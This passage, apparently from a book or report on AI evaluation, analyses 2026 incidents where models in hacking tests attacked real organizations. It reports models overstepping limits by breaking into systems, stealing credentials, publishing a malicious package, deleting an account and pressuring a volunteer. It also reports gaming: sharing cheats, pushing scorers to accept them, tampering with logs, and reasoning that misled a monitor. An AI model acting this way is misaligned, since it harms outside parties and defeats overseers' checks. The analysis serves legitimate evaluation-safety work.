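This division puts somebody in charge of M, S and C, at least for high-risk systems, but it doesn't guarantee that they run the right tests. Gringras notes that the Act does not require developers to repeat the usual safety benchmarks inside a scaffold or with open-ended questions. The Act has far fewer requirements for products outside the high-risk categories, so a company could combine a well-tested model with an untested scaffold and still comply.

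## AI tests run in wrongly configured environments

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had built these "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left some of the machines connected to the internet.

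According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew about the connection until OpenAI announced a similar incident on July 21 and Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day, it had found three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs. Four of the six runs had the same victim. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the filters that stop customers from misusing Claude, to measure everything the models could do.

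### What the models did

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name happened to match a real company's domain name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took more than 1,800 actions against the simulated target without finding the flag, then discovered the real company's website and broke in. Over the four runs, it took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data from a system in actual use. In one run, it also deleted a user's account.

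Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public collection of Python packages, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems ran it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of these companies exposed its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's database. Mythos 5 had written beforehand that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then argued that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

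An exercise automatically shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later recognized that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but a configuration error in Anthropic's testing software stopped the command from working. The model tried seven more times during the run and also broke into an unrelated organization's machine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

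### The false assumptions

The open connection was a configuration error. The testers had assumed that no machine in the exercise could reach the internet, and Anthropic told Claude that none could. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also calls the internet access unintentional. Neither company explains exactly what the two had misunderstood.

Other assumptions failed too, and someone could have checked each of them.

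| Assumption | What was true | A check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| No machine can reach the internet | Some could | Try to contact an outside address from every machine |
| Nobody uses the fictional company's name | It matched a real domain | Look up the name before each run |
| The target is available | One shut down after a day, and a model cut off another | Monitor the target during the run |
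| The model can end an impossible exercise | The command did not work | Try the command once |

The first check has to cover every machine. The internal research model reached the internet through its targets, so testing only the model's own machine might have revealed nothing wrong. Testers also need to check the name more than once. Irregular normally looks for real companies with the same name, but it overlooked this little-known domain, and somebody can register a new one later. It now plans to repeat such checks before each run.

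Reading records afterwards is a poor substitute. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample. A random 5% sample would have had a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of missing all six runs. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident then known went unnoticed for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

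The wording of the instructions also mattered. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The prohibition still applies when the network is wrongly configured. The statement about access is an assumption about the environment. If it is false, the model has no rule to follow and has a reason to dismiss any real system it finds as part of the simulation.

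### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic argued that Claude had been told to attack something and misinformed about where it was. Such exercises often use realistic targets, so a model could arguably be reasonable in treating whatever it found as part of the exercise.

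Some outside evidence supports this view. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken into a real website during Irregular's tests, after receiving the same false assurance about the internet. Irregular says that most leading models could easily exploit the site, and it does not think the incident reveals anything notable about a particular model. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. Models from two developers made the same mistake, but that does not show it was reasonable, because both may have the same weakness.

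The main evidence against Anthropic's first explanation is that Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped the attack for that reason. In two of the runs, it wrote that the real company must be part of the exercise.

By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its position and was describing both a failure of operational security and alignment problems. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. It now found that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased toward whatever let them continue.

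To test for bias, Anthropic showed each output from the original run in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognize most of the evidence, but seldom did so while pursuing the flag.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with small changes, to see what would have made the models stop.

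| Model | Change to the replayed run | How often the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system prohibiting access | 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A direct instruction prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | More evidence that the internet was real | About 45% |
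| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the machine was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |

Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so more evidence made no difference. It responded strongly to being told that it lacked permission, so better instructions would probably have prevented its attack. The case for blaming the model is stronger with Mythos 5. The added evidence made it say much more often that the target might be real, but it went ahead just as often. Even after the plain statement, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

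Anthropic's training decisions may have contributed. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other version because employees found it more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

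These findings come from the company that made the models, although they count against its earlier account. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to Anthropic's records and staff. Its November 2026 report on Anthropic's use of AI in research is separate from that work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

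### One model stopped and another continued

Only the newest of the three models in the July report stopped without being asked. Anthropic wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases.

The two models faced different situations. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its assigned target, so it had at least some reason to think the company was part of the exercise. The internal model had broken into a cloud account unconnected to its exercise. If the two had swapped tasks, Opus 4.7 might have been the one that stopped.

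The internal model's decision may also have been lucky. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might still have stopped later. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, its chance of stopping within 200 actions would be 68%. But the chances may not be independent, since a model that has justified continuing once may keep doing so.

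For a fairer comparison, Anthropic replayed each run with different models from the point just before the harmful actions. Its newer model Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay of Mythos 5's run, just under half the replays of Opus 4.7's and almost none of the internal model's. Mythos 5.1 declined in roughly 75% to 85% of the replays of each run. So the choice of model affects the outcome, but one situation is not enough to rank models. Each model also had to continue from another model's earlier actions, which it might never have taken itself.

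As another comparison, the *Incident Report* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, for which the testers had left an internet connection open on purpose. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

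This counts against blaming everything on a mistaken network setting, because AISI had not made that mistake. It had made other mistakes, however. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to conclude that no solution existed within the rules, and AISI gave the models no instructions on how they could use the internet. But Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. The runs were also not fully independent, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

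"Operational failure" and "alignment failure" are therefore compatible descriptions, like the competing explanations of the xterm flaw. Closing the connection would have prevented all the break-ins in Irregular's exercises. Even with the connection open, a model that stopped at the first good evidence that a system was real would have prevented most of the harm. In its final account, Anthropic identified a configuration error as the immediate cause and said it exposed a fault in the models that earlier testing had missed.

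### The package proxy at OpenAI

In the incident that prompted Anthropic's search, the models did have to break out of their sandboxes, which are isolated test environments and had no direct internet access. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models could install software packages only through Artifactory, a proxy that fetched packages for them. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold the solutions to the exercises. Artifactory's maker, JFrog, has confirmed a fix, according to Fortune (2026).

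Although the flaw was in Artifactory, and so looks like a coding fault in another company's product, OpenAI had chosen to connect the sandboxes to that product. OpenAI's technical report shows that agents had been misusing Artifactory for two months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | An agent left a message for others on the proxy, using a login that they all shared; the next day, other agents began finding such messages and adding their own |
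| May 26 | By this date, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the proxy |
| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights on the proxy |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–6 | The proxy failed under heavy use; OpenAI found the break-in, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the known weak points |
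| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents began reaching the internet again, through a different flaw |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |

The arrangement was also partly a configuration error. OpenAI intended each run to have its own isolated environment, but the shared login let agents in different runs exchange files. The agents did not need to exploit a software flaw to do this because their permissions were too broad.

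The route to the internet is harder to classify. OpenAI had a good reason to use a proxy, because many tasks need extra packages and a proxy is safer than a direct connection. OpenAI says the design reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. The design assumed that no agent could take control of the proxy. That assumption was weak, because the test measured whether agents could find unknown flaws and the proxy was one of the few programs they could reach. After June, the assumption was no longer reasonable. OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about but resumed the tests with the same kind of connection, and one more unknown flaw was enough to defeat it. It is fair to call the resumed arrangement a configuration error as well.

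OpenAI could have isolated the sandbox more strictly by copying the necessary packages into it beforehand and giving the proxy no outside connection, but this would have excluded tasks that need a package nobody had predicted. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block every connection by default except the one to the model.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also accepts that the models were at fault, describing their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack and found that none of its eight production models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on exercises that reward cheating carried it out in 38% of runs. All the models ran in the same simulated environment, so the difference came from training.

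Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had intended to test agents working alone, but the proxy let them work as a group. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym exercise. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

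### What the results describe

A test result applies to the model in the environment it actually ran in, which may differ from the one in the test plan. In terms of B = f(M, S, C), the testers in these cases knew which model they were running but were wrong about its environment.

A configuration error can lower or raise a score. If a target shuts down after 24 hours, a model that then fails to find the flag may still have the skill to find it. If agents share a cheat, a success may be weak evidence of what one of them could do alone. Evaluators who discover such an error therefore have to reconsider the scores from all affected runs, including those in which nothing harmful happened.

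The same limit applies to conclusions about safety. Anthropic had audited its models before release, but never in a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its rules. The incidents are also poor evidence of how Claude behaves for customers, because Anthropic had switched off filters that its tests indicate would have blocked all three July incidents.

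Evaluators could attach an audit claim to each result, like the one for the file server, stating who checked the network and when. They should also be careful about accepting the model's description of its environment. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could read that reasoning, which repeatedly described everything as simulated.

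Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a sealed simulation, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had stated that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake, and this time it was right. The results therefore don't show how often the same models would attack a system they had correctly identified as real. An open connection makes a test more realistic than a sealed one but puts strangers at risk. AISI used to accept that risk in exercises like the one in July, but now requires a specific justification.
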